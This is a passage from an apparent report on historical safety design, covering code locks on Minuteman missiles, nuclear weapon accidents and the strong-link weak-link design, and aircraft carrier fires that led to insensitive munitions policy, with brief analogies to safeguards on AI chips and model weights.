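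That history is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because the command's own historians wrote it decades before the argument began. It supports Blair's main point that crews before 1977 already had everything they needed to enable their missiles. The procedure the Air Force described to Congress matches the system after the change.

The evidence that the zeros were the code is weaker. The 1973 manual also refers to a "secure code" that became available when a crew member turned a switch. The equipment may have stored that code and released it while the panel was set to zeros. In that case the Air Force's denial could be literally true, and Blair could still be right that the lock did not stop anyone in the launch centre from enabling a missile.

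The 1962 start date that some press reports give for the use of the zeros is also doubtful. In August 1963 officials were still waiting for a feasibility study before deciding whether to put PALs on Minuteman, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

Bellovin adds that the disputed code was not strictly a PAL, because it controlled the missile and not the warhead. He believes Blair's account, and finds the zeros unsurprising because the Pentagon so feared a lock that might stop a legitimate launch. He also argues that PALs were a defence against capture and had nothing to do with American launch officers. Concerns about capture and allied custody did start the programme, but Wiesner's third aim explicitly included preventing unauthorized use by American forces.

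The 1977 change also shows how a lock can substitute for a person. Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty for years, in violation of the two-person rule. With the new code, a single waking officer could no longer enable a missile, so the command could permit the sleeping it had previously ignored.

### The conditions for use control

Codes are practical for nuclear weapons partly because there are few weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force changes the Minuteman launch codes every year by sending teams to the launch sites, in a process that can take up to 20 hours. At 20 hours per missile, a force of 1,000, the size Minuteman reached in the 1960s, would require 20,000 hours of work a year. A government can manage that, but it could not manage the equivalent work for an object that existed in millions of copies or that anyone could duplicate.

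Guards also have to keep physical custody of the weapons. A lock delays a thief, which helps most when soldiers are on their way to recover the weapon. Custody also lets the owner count its weapons, so if a bomb is missing from a bunker, the guards can discover the loss and search for that particular bomb.

Someone must also know who is entitled to the code and check that practice matches the plan, because a lock opens for anyone who has the code. If Blair is right, Secretary of Defense McNamara believed for years that a code restricted the launch of Minuteman missiles to people with proper authority. The hardware was in place, but on Blair's account every crew had access to the code and could enable the missiles.

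Finally, a thief must not be able to remove the lock and keep a working weapon. This condition is the hardest to meet when the lock is added late, and it also applies to proposed locks on AI chips and on model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Weapons engineers could meet it because they designed the warhead and the lock together and could ensure that trying to separate them would ruin the warhead.

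## Nuclear weapon accidents and the strong-link weak-link design, 1961 to the 1990s

Permissive action links stop people who lack the code from using a weapon, but a crash or fire can send energy through one that nobody is trying to use. This danger was minor in the first nuclear weapons because crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use. Until then, an accident could set off only the ordinary explosive. From 1957 the United States fielded "sealed-pit" weapons, with the nuclear material permanently inside the explosive. These needed less maintenance and suited forces on alert, as Donnell (2011) explains in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, but their safety depended on switches.

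Officials disagreed about how much the risk of an accidental detonation mattered. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called it a "negligible factor" in 1958, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Sandia engineers wrote in 1959 that safety was a matter of "playing percentages" as long as the weapons had to be ready for use.

### Goldsboro

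On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The aircraft was on airborne alert, a programme that kept nuclear-armed bombers flying around the clock. Five of the eight crew members survived. As the aircraft broke up, two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out, each with the explosive power of about 4 million tons of TNT.

One of the bombs went through almost its whole firing sequence. The crew could arm its power supply from the cockpit by pulling a cord that removed a pin. The pin had to move sideways, so a fall alone would not remove it, but the bomb bay twisted as the aircraft broke up and the pin came out. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) reproduces R. N. Brodie's account of what happened next, from a 1987 Sandia history. Internal power came on as the bomb left the aircraft. Switches responded to air pressure, the parachute opened, a timer ran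 and the batteries started. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The signal got no further because one switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery, and the bomb broke apart on impact. The National Security Archive reports that the shock turned the indicator on the bomb's safety switch to "armed" but damaged the electrical contacts needed for a detonation. The official summary reports no explosion, while Brodie wrote that the bomb's conventional explosive detonated. The Air Force never recovered one part containing uranium, and it bought an easement on the land to control digging there.

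Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* reports that Jones found the accident had damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on the bomb with the open parachute. Jones wrote that a single low-voltage switch "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". KSL's *Powerful atom bomb dropped on NC in 1961, document says* reports that he also concluded the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role".

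Switches of this kind were not very dependable. In a Sandia film that Wellerstein transcribes in part, an engineer mentions "30-some" incidents in which one had operated by accident. Donnell's slides give 25 such incidents between 1961 and 1981, caused by equipment faults and human error. A short circuit in the aircraft could supply the same low voltage as the cockpit control, and Weaver notes that a crew member could bump the control or play with it out of boredom.

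An engineer in the film says some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed. The switch did, because it blocked the signal as intended. But the four safeguards gave much less protection than four independent ones would have, because one accident removed three of them. The devices that respond to a fall responded to this one as they would have in an attack. Only the switch depended on a decision by the crew, and stray electricity could have the same effect as that decision.

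### Bunker Hill, Palomares and Thule

At Bunker Hill air base in Indiana on 8 December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons was taxiing on ice. The jet blast from the aircraft ahead helped push it off the taxiway, where it struck a concrete manhole box and caught fire. Parts of all five weapons burned, but the contamination stayed near the crash. According to Wolfgang's *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (2012), the weapons' designers had not anticipated the combination of extreme cold followed by intense heat. He argues that the accident showed the weakness of designing a weapon against a list of specific conditions, since the next accident might involve conditions that are not on the list.

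Two later accidents spread plutonium over a wide area. In the first, on 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, Spain, killing seven people. By most accounts, the conventional explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs detonated on the ground, although the National Security Archive says three. One bomb fell into the Mediterranean, and the US Navy did not recover it until April. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States.

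On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and fire destroyed its four bombs. The clean-up removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water. The military ended airborne alert the next day.

None of the 32 American nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980 produced even a partial nuclear explosion. That record shows only that the chance of a nuclear explosion was below about 7 percent per accident, with 90 percent confidence. Some of the early accidents are even weaker evidence of safety, because the weapons had no nuclear capsule inside.

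### The numerical goals of 1968

On 14 March 1968, Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, sent the Atomic Energy Commission numerical limits on accidental nuclear detonation. The limits apply to detonations caused by component failures before the weapon receives the signal that begins arming.

| Environment | What the weapon must do | Maximum chance of nuclear detonation |
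|---|---|---|
| Normal: expected storage, transport and operations | Stay safe and remain reliable | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal: accidents such as fires and crashes | Stay safe, but need not work afterwards | 1 in 1,000,000 per accident |

A companion requirement covers a crash that sets off the ordinary explosive directly. If the explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The weapon's nuclear design must meet this limit without a separate safety device, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990).

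Brodie described the overall goal as an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. The figures for individual weapons and accidents roughly add up to this. If each of 10,000 weapons has a one-in-a-billion risk over its lifetime, their combined risk is one in 100,000, or one in a million a year if they last ten years. Accidents had happened about once a year on average, so a one-in-a-million risk per accident adds about another one in a million a year.

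Walske's letter also settled an argument about whether to include the probability of the accident itself. Weaver says that some agencies had assumed an accident and asked how the weapon would respond, while others had also multiplied by the probability of the accident. With the second method, a weapon that would explode in one crash out of 100 could look acceptable if analysts thought crashes were rare enough. The limit for abnormal environments rules this out because it assumes the accident has happened.

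### Why tests could not show that older weapons met the goals

Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a million takes millions of trials, and each realistic accident test destroys a weapon. Older weapons also responded unpredictably to accidents, so surviving one fire was poor evidence that they would survive the next.

Analysts had built elaborate computer models and fault trees on assumptions about what would happen to ordinary parts in an accident, and they counted on some of that damage to keep the weapon safe. They assumed, for example, that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would make the weapon a dud. Plummer and Greenwood say that some of these assumptions had no technical basis. A short circuit might instead cause further damage that left the weapon in a more dangerous state.

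Sandia formed a safety department in 1968 to examine the problem, and its engineers began burning and crushing components. Melted circuit boards connected lines that were supposed to stay apart. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact could force switches closed. The department collected the damaged parts in a "burned board room" to show visiting officials.

The number of possible accidents made safety harder to ensure. Donnell advises designers to assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may occur together, or one after another in the worst possible order. He adds in his slides that the most severe conditions are not necessarily the most hazardous. A fierce fire may destroy everything, but a moderate one may damage a barrier and leave the rest of the weapon working.

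### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia responded by making a small part of the weapon behave predictably, so that safety would not depend on how the rest burned. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates Project Crescent, an effort to develop a "super-safe bomb", to 1968–1970. By August 1972, *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* (Sandia Laboratories, 1972) had set out the main ideas. The resulting design approach is called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, or ENDS.

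Isolation means keeping the parts that can set off the weapon away from any energy that could operate them. Designers put these parts inside an exclusion region, a space surrounded on all sides by a barrier. A barrier that always blocked this energy would keep the weapon safe, but the crew could never fire it. Designers therefore build strong links into the barrier. These are rugged switches that block the firing energy until they receive a particular signal.

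Incompatibility means choosing an opening signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. The older safety switches operated on simple electric power, which was available throughout the aircraft. A strong link instead requires a unique signal, a long pattern of pulses. Plummer and Greenwood say that the pattern often has 24 steps. If each step took one of two forms at random, the chance of getting all 24 right would be about one in 17 million. Electrical faults are not random in that way, and many repeat, so engineers also analyse each pattern to make sure it does not resemble anything a fault might produce.

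Most strong links lock up after one wrong pattern and accept no further attempts. The weapon does not store the pattern until someone deliberately arms it, so a damaged circuit inside cannot send the pattern by mistake. The pattern has to be unlikely to occur by chance, but unlike the code of a permissive action link, it does not have to be secret.

The weapon typically has two strong links, one that responds to human intent and one that responds to the weapon's flight. The engineers wanted evidence of both because a sensor cannot clearly distinguish an intended drop from an accidental one, as the 1972 paper acknowledges. At Goldsboro, a strong link that responded to human intent would have kept blocking the circuit even if stray voltage had reached it.

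Inoperability means that the weapon must permanently lose its ability to detonate before its barriers melt or break, as any barrier eventually will. Designers achieve this with a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to fire but that fails early in an accident. A common choice is the capacitor that stores the firing energy, made with materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. Some AI researchers now try to build models that similarly lose an ability when someone alters them.

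Engineers use independent safety subsystems to meet the required failure probabilities. Brewer describes three, and Sandia asserts that each will fail no more than once in 1,000 times. In normal conditions all three protect the weapon, so the combined chance of failure is at most one in a billion. For an accident the engineers count only two, which gives at most one in a million. Wolfgang gives the example of a downed power line whose current bypasses an ordinary safety switch but is still blocked by both strong links.

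As with the locks in a fuze, the subsystems must not share a cause of failure, so Brewer recommends different materials, different kinds of energy, physical separation and even separate design teams. Plummer and Greenwood add that each strong link should ideally have its own weak link, but lack of space has sometimes prevented this. Two strong links that depend on the same weak link are not independent protections in a fire.

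### Which part fails first in a fire

Donnell's slides give an example in which the weak link fails at 300°F and the strong link at 1,100°F. Below 300°F the weapon could still work, but the strong link keeps firing energy out. Between 300°F and 1,100°F the strong link still blocks the energy, and the weapon can no longer use it because the weak link has failed. Above 1,100°F the strong link may let energy through, but the weapon still cannot use it.

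Wolfgang calls this a thermal race and compares it to an ice cream bar and a steel lock in the same fire. Suppose both parts start at 70°F and each warms at a steady rate. The rates below are invented for illustration.

| Fire | Weak link fails after | Strong link fails after |
|---|---|---|
| Slow: both parts warm by 10°F a minute | 23 minutes | 103 minutes |
| Fast: both parts warm by 100°F a minute | 2.3 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
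| Uneven: weak link warms by 20°F a minute, strong link by 100°F | 11.5 minutes | 10.3 minutes |

The fast fire is ten times as intense as the slow one, but the weak link still fails first. The designer doesn't need to know how hot the fire will be or how long it will last, provided that both parts heat at about the same rate, so the design can protect against accidents that nobody has predicted. The claim is also easier to test, because engineers can measure the temperature at which a part fails without burning large numbers of weapons.

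The exact chance of a fire matters much less to this argument than the order in which the parts fail. Halving the number of fires would be worthwhile because it would halve the total risk, but it would not make a weapon already in a fire any safer. If the parts failed in the wrong order in one fire out of 100, the weapon in that fire would lose its assured protection, however rare fires were. Safety engineers also control the order of failure directly through their choice of materials, while the number of fires depends on how the military moves and stores its weapons.

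Uneven heating can make the strong link fail before the weak link. In the third fire, flames heat the strong link directly while the weak link stays cooler. The strong link fails when the weak link has reached only about 276°F, and for just over a minute the weapon can still work without a dependable barrier. With these temperatures, the strong link fails first whenever it warms more than about four and a half times as fast as the weak link. This failure would not by itself cause a nuclear explosion, since the right kind of energy would also have to arrive before the weak link failed. But the designers could no longer claim that the order of failure had made the weapon safe.

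Plummer and Greenwood report that in the first generation of strong links, the capacitor was not always close to the strong link, so a local hot spot could defeat the strong link before the capacitor failed. The remedy is to put the two side by side so that they are exposed to the same heat. In one later design, the moving part that completed the firing path was itself the weak link.

Analysts at Sandia now directly calculate the probability that the weak links will fail to disable the system before the strong links give way. *Probability of loss of assured safety in temperature dependent systems* (Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf, 2006) defines this as the probability of loss of assured safety. *Probability of loss of assured safety in systems*, a later paper by Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry, separates random variation between parts and accidents from the analysts' lack of knowledge. A wide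 temperature margin helps with both kinds of uncertainty, but neither calculation can make up for a poor understanding of how heat would reach the links.

### Two decades to equip half the stockpile

ENDS entered service in 1977 on one version of the Air Force's B61 bomb, but older weapons remained in use without it. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice-president of Sandia, had written that seven air-delivered weapon systems needed retirement or modification. The National Security Archive, drawing on Stevens's history, reports that the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded with "mostly delaying actions". The burned circuit boards angered some defence officials, who took them as a challenge to their management of the stockpile.

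A wider review in the mid-1970s could not determine how unsafe any particular weapon was. According to Brodie, senior officials decided that more studies and gradual replacement were acceptable because no accidental nuclear detonation had occurred. Sandia's engineers objected and identified four weapons that needed attention on a "time urgent" basis. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but Brodie still considered the four a concern in his 1987 history.

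Much of the delay came from the expense of retrofitting and from competing military demands. Plummer and Greenwood note that some older firing systems had no room for strong links. Military officers also worried that extra switches would make the weapons less reliable. Pride played a part too. When Sandia offered the services an earlier safety device nicknamed the "goofproofer", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

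Congress asked a panel led by the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell to investigate after concerns about several weapons became public in 1990. The most prominent was the warhead of the SRAM-A missile, which bombers carried while on alert at their bases. By the end of the year Defense Secretary Richard Cheney had permanently banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

The Drell panel reported in December 1990 that serious safety issues had gone unattended for at least a decade. It cited an earlier review, which had called it "distressing" that the government identified technical improvements in 1973 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984. Weaver says that only half the stockpile had ENDS in 1990. The panel saw no technical reason for further delay and recommended equipping every weapon with it. The panel also wanted to shift the burden of proof to a weapon's supporters,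 who would have to show in a dispute that it was safe. Officials in the 1970s had done roughly the opposite, treating the absence of a disaster as a reason to wait.

The strong links and weak links in ENDS control the electrical path to a nuclear detonation, but they cannot stop a crash from setting off the conventional explosive and scattering plutonium, as happened at Palomares. The panel therefore recommended less sensitive explosives for bombs and cruise missiles on aircraft. These have about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosives, so a warhead needs more of them. In 1998, Plummer and Greenwood wrote that the oldest American weapons still had no strong links that required a unique signal.

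### Sagan's doubts about safety by design

Weaver thinks overconfidence slowed progress as much as worry about reliability did. He cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose *The Limits of Safety* (1993) challenges the belief that careful design and strict procedures can make complex, dangerous systems safe. Sagan argues that organizations have conflicting goals, learn poorly from near misses, and add backups that interact in ways nobody foresaw.

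The flight that ended at Thule was a backup of this kind. The Air Force kept a B-52 near the early-warning radar station there at all hours so that, if the station went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether an attack had destroyed it. But if the bomber had crashed into the station, or one of its bombs had exploded nearby, headquarters could have mistaken the accident for an attack. Strong links and weak links would have made a nuclear explosion less likely, but they could not have prevented the crash or a false alarm.

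ENDS answers part of Sagan's criticism. In a fire, a weak link does not depend on a tired crew following a checklist or a commander noticing the danger in time. Specialists at a 2012 workshop were not greatly concerned about the safety of existing American warheads and worried more about security and command. But an organization first has to pay for the design and install it, and American officials took decades to do so. The quickest improvement came from a change in operations. Airborne alert ended a day after the Thule accident, and in 1990 the Drell panel reported that no American weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident since then.

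Better design also does not stop an organization from losing track of its weapons. In 2007 the Air Force mistakenly sent six cruise missiles carrying nuclear warheads from its Minot base to its Barksdale base. Nobody guarded them for hours after they arrived, according to the National Security Archive. The laboratories have had trouble preserving their knowledge, too. They stopped designing new weapons in the early 1990s, and many experienced engineers left or moved to other work. When a team began modernizing a submarine warhead in the 2000s, Weaver writes, its new engineers had to track down the reasons for their predecessors' safety choices before they could develop their own.

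## Aircraft carrier fires and the insensitive munitions policy, 1966 to today

Heat from outside, such as from a fire, can make ordinary explosive react without any signal from the fuze. Engineers call this cook-off. Strong links and weak links cannot prevent it because it needs no electricity. Between 1966 and 1969, bombs and rocket warheads cooked off in fires on three US Navy aircraft carriers, and 206 people died.

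| Ship and date | What started the fire | First explosion of a bomb or warhead | Dead | Injured | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Oriskany*, 26 October 1966 | A flare lit by accident | Soon after the flare ignited | 44 | 138 or 156 | 3 |
| USS *Forrestal*, 29 July 1967 | A rocket fired by accident | 94 seconds into the fire | 134 | 161 | 21 |
| USS *Enterprise*, 14 January 1969 | Hot exhaust on a rocket warhead | The warhead's explosion began the fire, and a bomb followed after 3 minutes | 28 | 314 or 344 | 15 |

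The lower injury counts are the Navy's, as given in *H-008-6* (Cox, 2017), one of a series of histories by the director of the Navy's historical command. The higher counts come from an online history of munitions safety.

While *Oriskany* was off Vietnam, two sailors were putting unused magnesium flares back into storage. *The USS ORISKANY (CVA-34) fire and munition explosions*, a chapter of that online history, explains that nobody had reset one flare's igniter to safe. When a sailor dropped the flare, the fall pulled its safety lanyard and lit it. One of the two threw it into a locker and shut the door. The locker also held rocket warheads filled with Composition B, a widely used explosive that reacts readily to heat. A warhead soon detonated and sent fire and smoke into the hangar, and a second spread the fire. The ship's sprinklers had little effect on magnesium burning at about 5,400°F,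 according to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of October 29*. All but one of the dead suffocated.

### How the *Forrestal* rocket lost both its safeguards

The *Forrestal* fire began with a Zuni, an unguided 5-inch rocket that an aircraft fires electrically from a pod under its wing. The rocket was on an F-4 Phantom parked among more than 20 fuelled and armed aircraft about to attack North Vietnam. Two safeguards normally kept electric current from reaching a rocket on deck.

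One safeguard was a cable, called the pigtail, that connected the launcher to the aircraft. Under official instructions, crews were to plug it in just before takeoff. The National Interest's *How a Tragic Fire Nearly Destroyed a U.S. Navy Aircraft Carrier* says most people took this to mean on the catapult, where a rocket fired by mistake would fly out to sea. The other was a pin that blocked the firing current, and crews had to leave it in place until seconds before launch.

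Both steps slowed a crowded launch schedule, so the deck crews had begun to do them early. *Was it the Radar?* (In Compliance Magazine) reports that a weapon loader plugged in the cable and removed the pin at 10:45, before the Phantom's engines had started. The pilot, James Bangert, was his squadron's armament safety officer. He disliked the early connection, but the crew assured him that the new procedure was approved, and he was counting on the pin as his last protection. Nobody had told him the loader had removed it. A few minutes later he switched the aircraft from external to internal power, and a surge fired a rocket across the deck.

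Either safeguard could have stopped the rocket, and the two were physically separate. But the pressure to launch quickly was a common cause of failure, because it led the crew to remove both. Naval Safety Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA 59) Fire* also blames flaws in the launcher's design, waivers granted under time pressure, and commanders who took too little part in changing the procedures.

The rocket tore open the fuel tank of an A-4 Skyhawk and went on into the sea. Its warhead did not explode, because its safety mechanism had kept it from arming during the flight of only about 100 feet. The impact also knocked at least one 1,000-pound bomb off the Skyhawk. That bomb's fuze had not armed either, and the bomb did not explode when it fell, but it landed in burning fuel.

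### Ten minutes expected, 94 seconds available

Chief Gerald Farrier, who led the deck's specialist firefighting team, was at the bomb with an extinguisher 54 seconds after the fire began. His team had trained for fires around the newer Mark 83 bomb. They expected about ten minutes before the bomb reacted, and then only a weak explosion.

The bomb in front of him was an AN-M65, more than ten years old. The Navy was dropping Mark 83s on North Vietnam faster than factories could make them, and had sent *Forrestal* the older type the day before. The AN-M65 had a thinner case than the Mark 83 and contained Composition B. Some of the bombs were leaking at the seams, according to DVIDS's *Fire Aboard Ship*. The ship's ordnance officer considered them an imminent danger and wanted to throw them overboard. That would have meant canceling the day's mission, and Cox writes that Captain John Beling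 reluctantly accepted the risk.

The bomb exploded 94 seconds into the fire and killed Farrier and 26 other firefighters. A second bomb exploded nine seconds later, and seven more major explosions followed within about five minutes. The blasts broke through the armoured flight deck, and burning fuel poured into the compartments below, where 91 of the 134 victims died. Fifty of them were night crew who had been asleep. *The Impact of the USS Forrestal's 1967 Fire on United States Navy* (Stewart, 2004) summarizes the official investigation, which Rear Admiral Forsyth Massey led.

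Massey's board concluded that no crew, however skilled, could have put the fire out before the first explosion with the equipment on board. Investigators later tested ten of the ship's foam stations without warning the crew. Eight produced foam within 45 seconds, one took four minutes, and one produced none. Nine of the ten would have been useful if the crew had had ten minutes before the first explosion, but they had only 94 seconds. Even the fastest station, which took 17 seconds, would have left them 77 seconds to put out burning fuel in a 32-knot wind.

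The fire also allows a rough comparison between old and new bombs. In Compliance Magazine lists ten old AN-M65s on the aircraft waiting to launch, along with 72 bombs of other types. According to later analysis reported by Cox, at least nine bombs exploded on the flight deck, eight of them AN-M65s. By that count, eight of the ten old bombs exploded, and perhaps one of the other 72, though Massey's board attributed some of the holes in the deck to 500-pound and 750-pound bombs. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the newer bombs, because the old ones were close to where the fire started and sailors pushed other bombs overboard, but position alone is unlikely to account for so large a difference.

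### What *Enterprise* showed about newer bombs

*Enterprise* had no old, unstable bombs on board when it caught fire 18 months later. Its crew was also much better trained. Cox (2019) reports in *H-025-2* that 96 percent of the ship's company and 86 percent of the air wing had formal firefighting training. On *Forrestal* the figures were about 50 percent and zero.

This fire began because somebody had parked an engine-starting unit with its exhaust blowing onto a Zuni warhead under a Phantom's wing. No electrical fault was involved. The exhaust could reach 590°F at two feet, and the board of inquiry found that 358°F was enough to cook off the warhead in about 78 seconds. A junior airman noticed and tried to warn the others, but they either did not hear him over the jets or did not understand. Crews on other carriers had already had near misses with starter exhaust, but word had not spread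 widely enough.

The warhead's explosion punctured the aircraft's fuel tanks and started a fire. About a minute later, three more Zuni warheads blew holes in the deck. A 500-pound Mark 82 bomb, a newer design, exploded after three minutes. According to *The USS ENTERPRISE (CVAN-65) fire and munition explosions*, another followed about 40 seconds later. A rack of three then exploded beside a tanker aircraft carrying 6,000 gallons of fuel. There were 18 explosions in all.

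The newer bombs gave the crew about twice as long as Farrier had, but far less than ten minutes. Fragments from the Zuni warheads may have damaged the bombs before the fire heated them, and testing one intact bomb in a fuel fire would not reveal that weakness. The Navy redesigned the starting unit to blow its exhaust upwards. That removed one source of heat, but a crash or an enemy attack could still start a fire under an armed aircraft.

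### Changing the explosive

Heat acts directly on a bomb's main charge, so the bomb can explode even when its fuze works perfectly. Better fuzes could not have saved Farrier's team, which is why the explosive and its case had to change.

A hot explosive slowly decomposes and gives off heat. If it produces heat faster than the heat can escape, its temperature climbs until it ignites. In the open, many explosives then only burn. Inside a sealed steel case, the gas cannot escape, so the pressure rises, which makes the explosive burn faster. The case may burst violently, or the burning may turn into a detonation, in which a shock wave consumes the explosive almost instantly.

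Engineers design insensitive munitions to interrupt this process. The most direct method is to use an explosive that is harder to set off. Some modern fillings hold the explosive crystals in a rubbery plastic, which cushions them against impact. Others use more stable chemicals. In 2010 the US Army approved IMX-101, a less sensitive substitute for TNT, for use in artillery shells.

A second method is to let the gas out through a plug or seam in the case that softens in a fire and opens before much pressure builds up. Like the weak link in a nuclear weapon, this vent protects people by failing early, and it works only if the heat reaches it in time. It also does little against a fast fragment, which can start a violent reaction before the vent opens.

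Barriers and packaging protect munitions from one another by stopping fragments and weakening the shock when one explodes. The Army increased its research on packing after explosions destroyed much of its ammunition at Qui Nhon and Da Nang in Vietnam in 1969, but kept using TNT and Composition B. Packaging no longer protects a bomb once a crew has unpacked it and hung it on an aircraft.

An insensitive bomb should still do all the damage its makers intended. Its explosive can detonate fully because the booster delivers a much stronger shock than a fire or a rifle bullet does. Designers rely on this difference much as the designers of strong links rely on a signal that an accident is unlikely to imitate. Developers who filter an AI model's training data also change the material itself, but they do so to remove a dangerous ability, whereas the bomb keeps its full effect.

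Safety again conflicts with reliability here, because an explosive that is less likely to detonate in an accident is also harder for its own booster to detonate. The designer may therefore need a more powerful booster to avoid duds.

### Six threats and the reactions that pass

STANAG 4439 sets NATO's requirements for insensitive munitions, and MIL-STD-2105 is the American test standard. Testers expose a munition to six threats and grade its reaction. Type I is a full detonation and Type II is a partial one. Type III is an explosion, in which the burning is fast enough to burst the case violently. Type IV is a deflagration, which is milder but may still throw parts of the munition some distance. Type V is burning, and Type VI is no reaction.

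| Threat | What testers do | A situation it represents | Most violent reaction that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast heating | Surround the munition with a fuel fire | A fire on a flight deck | Type V |
| Slow heating | Warm it gradually for many hours | A fire in the next compartment | Type V |
| Bullet impact | Shoot it with heavy machine-gun bullets | An attack on a truck or depot | Type V |
| Fragment impact | Hit it with a steel fragment at very high speed | A shell bursting nearby | Type V |
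| Neighbouring explosion | Detonate an identical munition beside it | One bomb exploding in a magazine | Type III |
| Shaped-charge jet | Hit it with a narrow, very fast jet of metal | A strike by an anti-tank weapon | Type III |

Slow heating is often among the hardest of the six tests to pass, though it seems the gentlest. It brings the whole charge close to its ignition temperature, so when one part ignites, the rest is ready to react. A fuel fire ignites the outer layer of explosive while the middle is still cool, and the case may open early.

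The limit is looser for the last two threats because they can deliver a shock comparable to the booster's, and an explosive that barely reacted to such a shock might not detonate on command. The looser limit still helps in a magazine. If one bomb detonates and its neighbours only burst, people nearby may die, but the detonation does not spread through the whole store.

In a Type V result, the munition burns, which adds to the fire and may throw debris a short way. But a team in Farrier's position would still be facing the kind of fire they had trained to fight, only larger.

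Each test can destroy the munition, so programmes test few samples. In the foreword to MIL-STD-2105, the Department of Defense recommends combining these tests with those for transport and basic safety, to use as few samples as possible. If testers burn two bombs of the same design and both pass, they can be 90 percent confident only that fewer than about 68 percent of such bombs would fail. Two burns will probably expose a design that usually reacts violently, but they cannot show that violent reactions are rare.

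### From a Navy policy to federal law

After the *Forrestal* fire, the Navy first changed its ships and procedures. It went back to training every crew member to fight fires, installed systems to wash burning fuel off flight decks, and created a board to review the explosive safety of its weapons. It had no general policy on the munitions themselves until 1984, when Admiral James Watkins was Chief of Naval Operations. *Strike weapons and IM master plans published* quotes the Navy's 1986 master plan, which aimed to convert the entire arsenal to insensitive munitions by 1995 "without significantly impacting operational capability".

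The offices that bought the Navy's weapons resisted the policy. According to *Revision of the Navy Insensitive Munition policy*, two years after the policy was approved, hardly anyone in those offices believed it would last, and their procurement documents reflected this. The Navy revised the policy three times, partly in response to their opposition. The first revision added rules for reporting progress and obtaining waivers. The offices' resistance is understandable, because a manager answers for the cost, schedule and performance of one weapon, while the benefit of a milder explosive goes mainly to the people and weapons around it.

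Navy ships also carry munitions that other services develop, so converting the Navy's own weapons would not have been enough. *Joint service Insensitive Munition policy* describes Rear Admiral Meyer's concern that sensitive Army and Air Force munitions in a ship's magazine could cancel out the Navy's efforts. He pressed for a common policy, and the services' Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which approves what new weapons must be able to do, took up the matter in October 1985.

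Congress put the goal into law in December 2001 through section 834 of Public Law 107-107, which Wifcon's *Requirements Regarding Insensitive Munitions* reproduces. The resulting one-sentence provision, 10 U.S.C. 2389, requires the secretary of defense to ensure, "to the extent practicable", that "insensitive munitions under development or procurement are safe" when exposed to unplanned stimuli.

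Read literally, the law requires insensitive munitions to be safe but does not require any munition to be insensitive. Pentagon officials have read it more broadly. *U.S. DoD Insensitive Munitions Program*, a presentation by Melita, a senior official for munitions, omits the word "insensitive" when quoting the law and states that "IM is the Law". The words "to the extent practicable" still allow exceptions, and the law covers only weapons under development or procurement. Such a law would not have applied to the AN-M65s on *Forrestal*, which had been in storage for years.

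According to conference slides from NDIA (2007), an association of American defence companies, the Pentagon's oversight council asked in 2003 for a research effort across the whole department, and from July 2004 the department required annual plans for making munitions less sensitive. The department also funds a joint programme to develop the technology.

### Exemptions, costs and old bombs

Progress after the law was slow. In 2005 the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile was still the only major Air Force weapon that met the requirements. IMEMG's *United States*, a page from a European association of munitions makers, is much more favorable, stating that most American munitions comply with STANAG 4439, but it includes munitions exempted by the oversight council. A bomb that would detonate in a fire may therefore count as compliant if it has an exemption.

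IMEMG doesn't give the number of exemptions or the number of munitions that pass all six tests, so "most" is weak evidence of how the stockpile would behave in an accident. A count of compliant weapons would also exclude a munition that burns without exploding in a fuel fire but detonates when a fragment hits it, even though that munition is much safer than an AN-M65.

The Navy still allowed for waivers twenty years after its original deadline. A September 2015 instruction included a procedure for requesting them outside the regular cycle.

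Some of the exceptions have good technical reasons. A less sensitive filling may carry less energy, as do the explosives the Drell panel recommended for nuclear weapons. Newer conventional fillings can come close to the energy of the originals, but if one carries less, the designer has to enlarge the warhead or accept a weaker effect. A missile that must fit an existing launcher has little room for a larger warhead. Each new filling also needs its own factory process and tests.

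Accidents are expensive too. The *Oriskany* fire cost about $11 million, *Forrestal* more than $130 million and *Enterprise* more than $126 million, or about $267 million in total at the prices of the time. If, for illustration, a safer filling had added $100 to the price of each bomb, the cost of the three fires would have covered the extra expense for 2.67 million bombs. At $1,000 each, it would have covered 267,000, and the financial case would have depended much more on which bombs the Navy converted. These calculations do not include the 206 deaths or the months *Forrestal* was out of the war.

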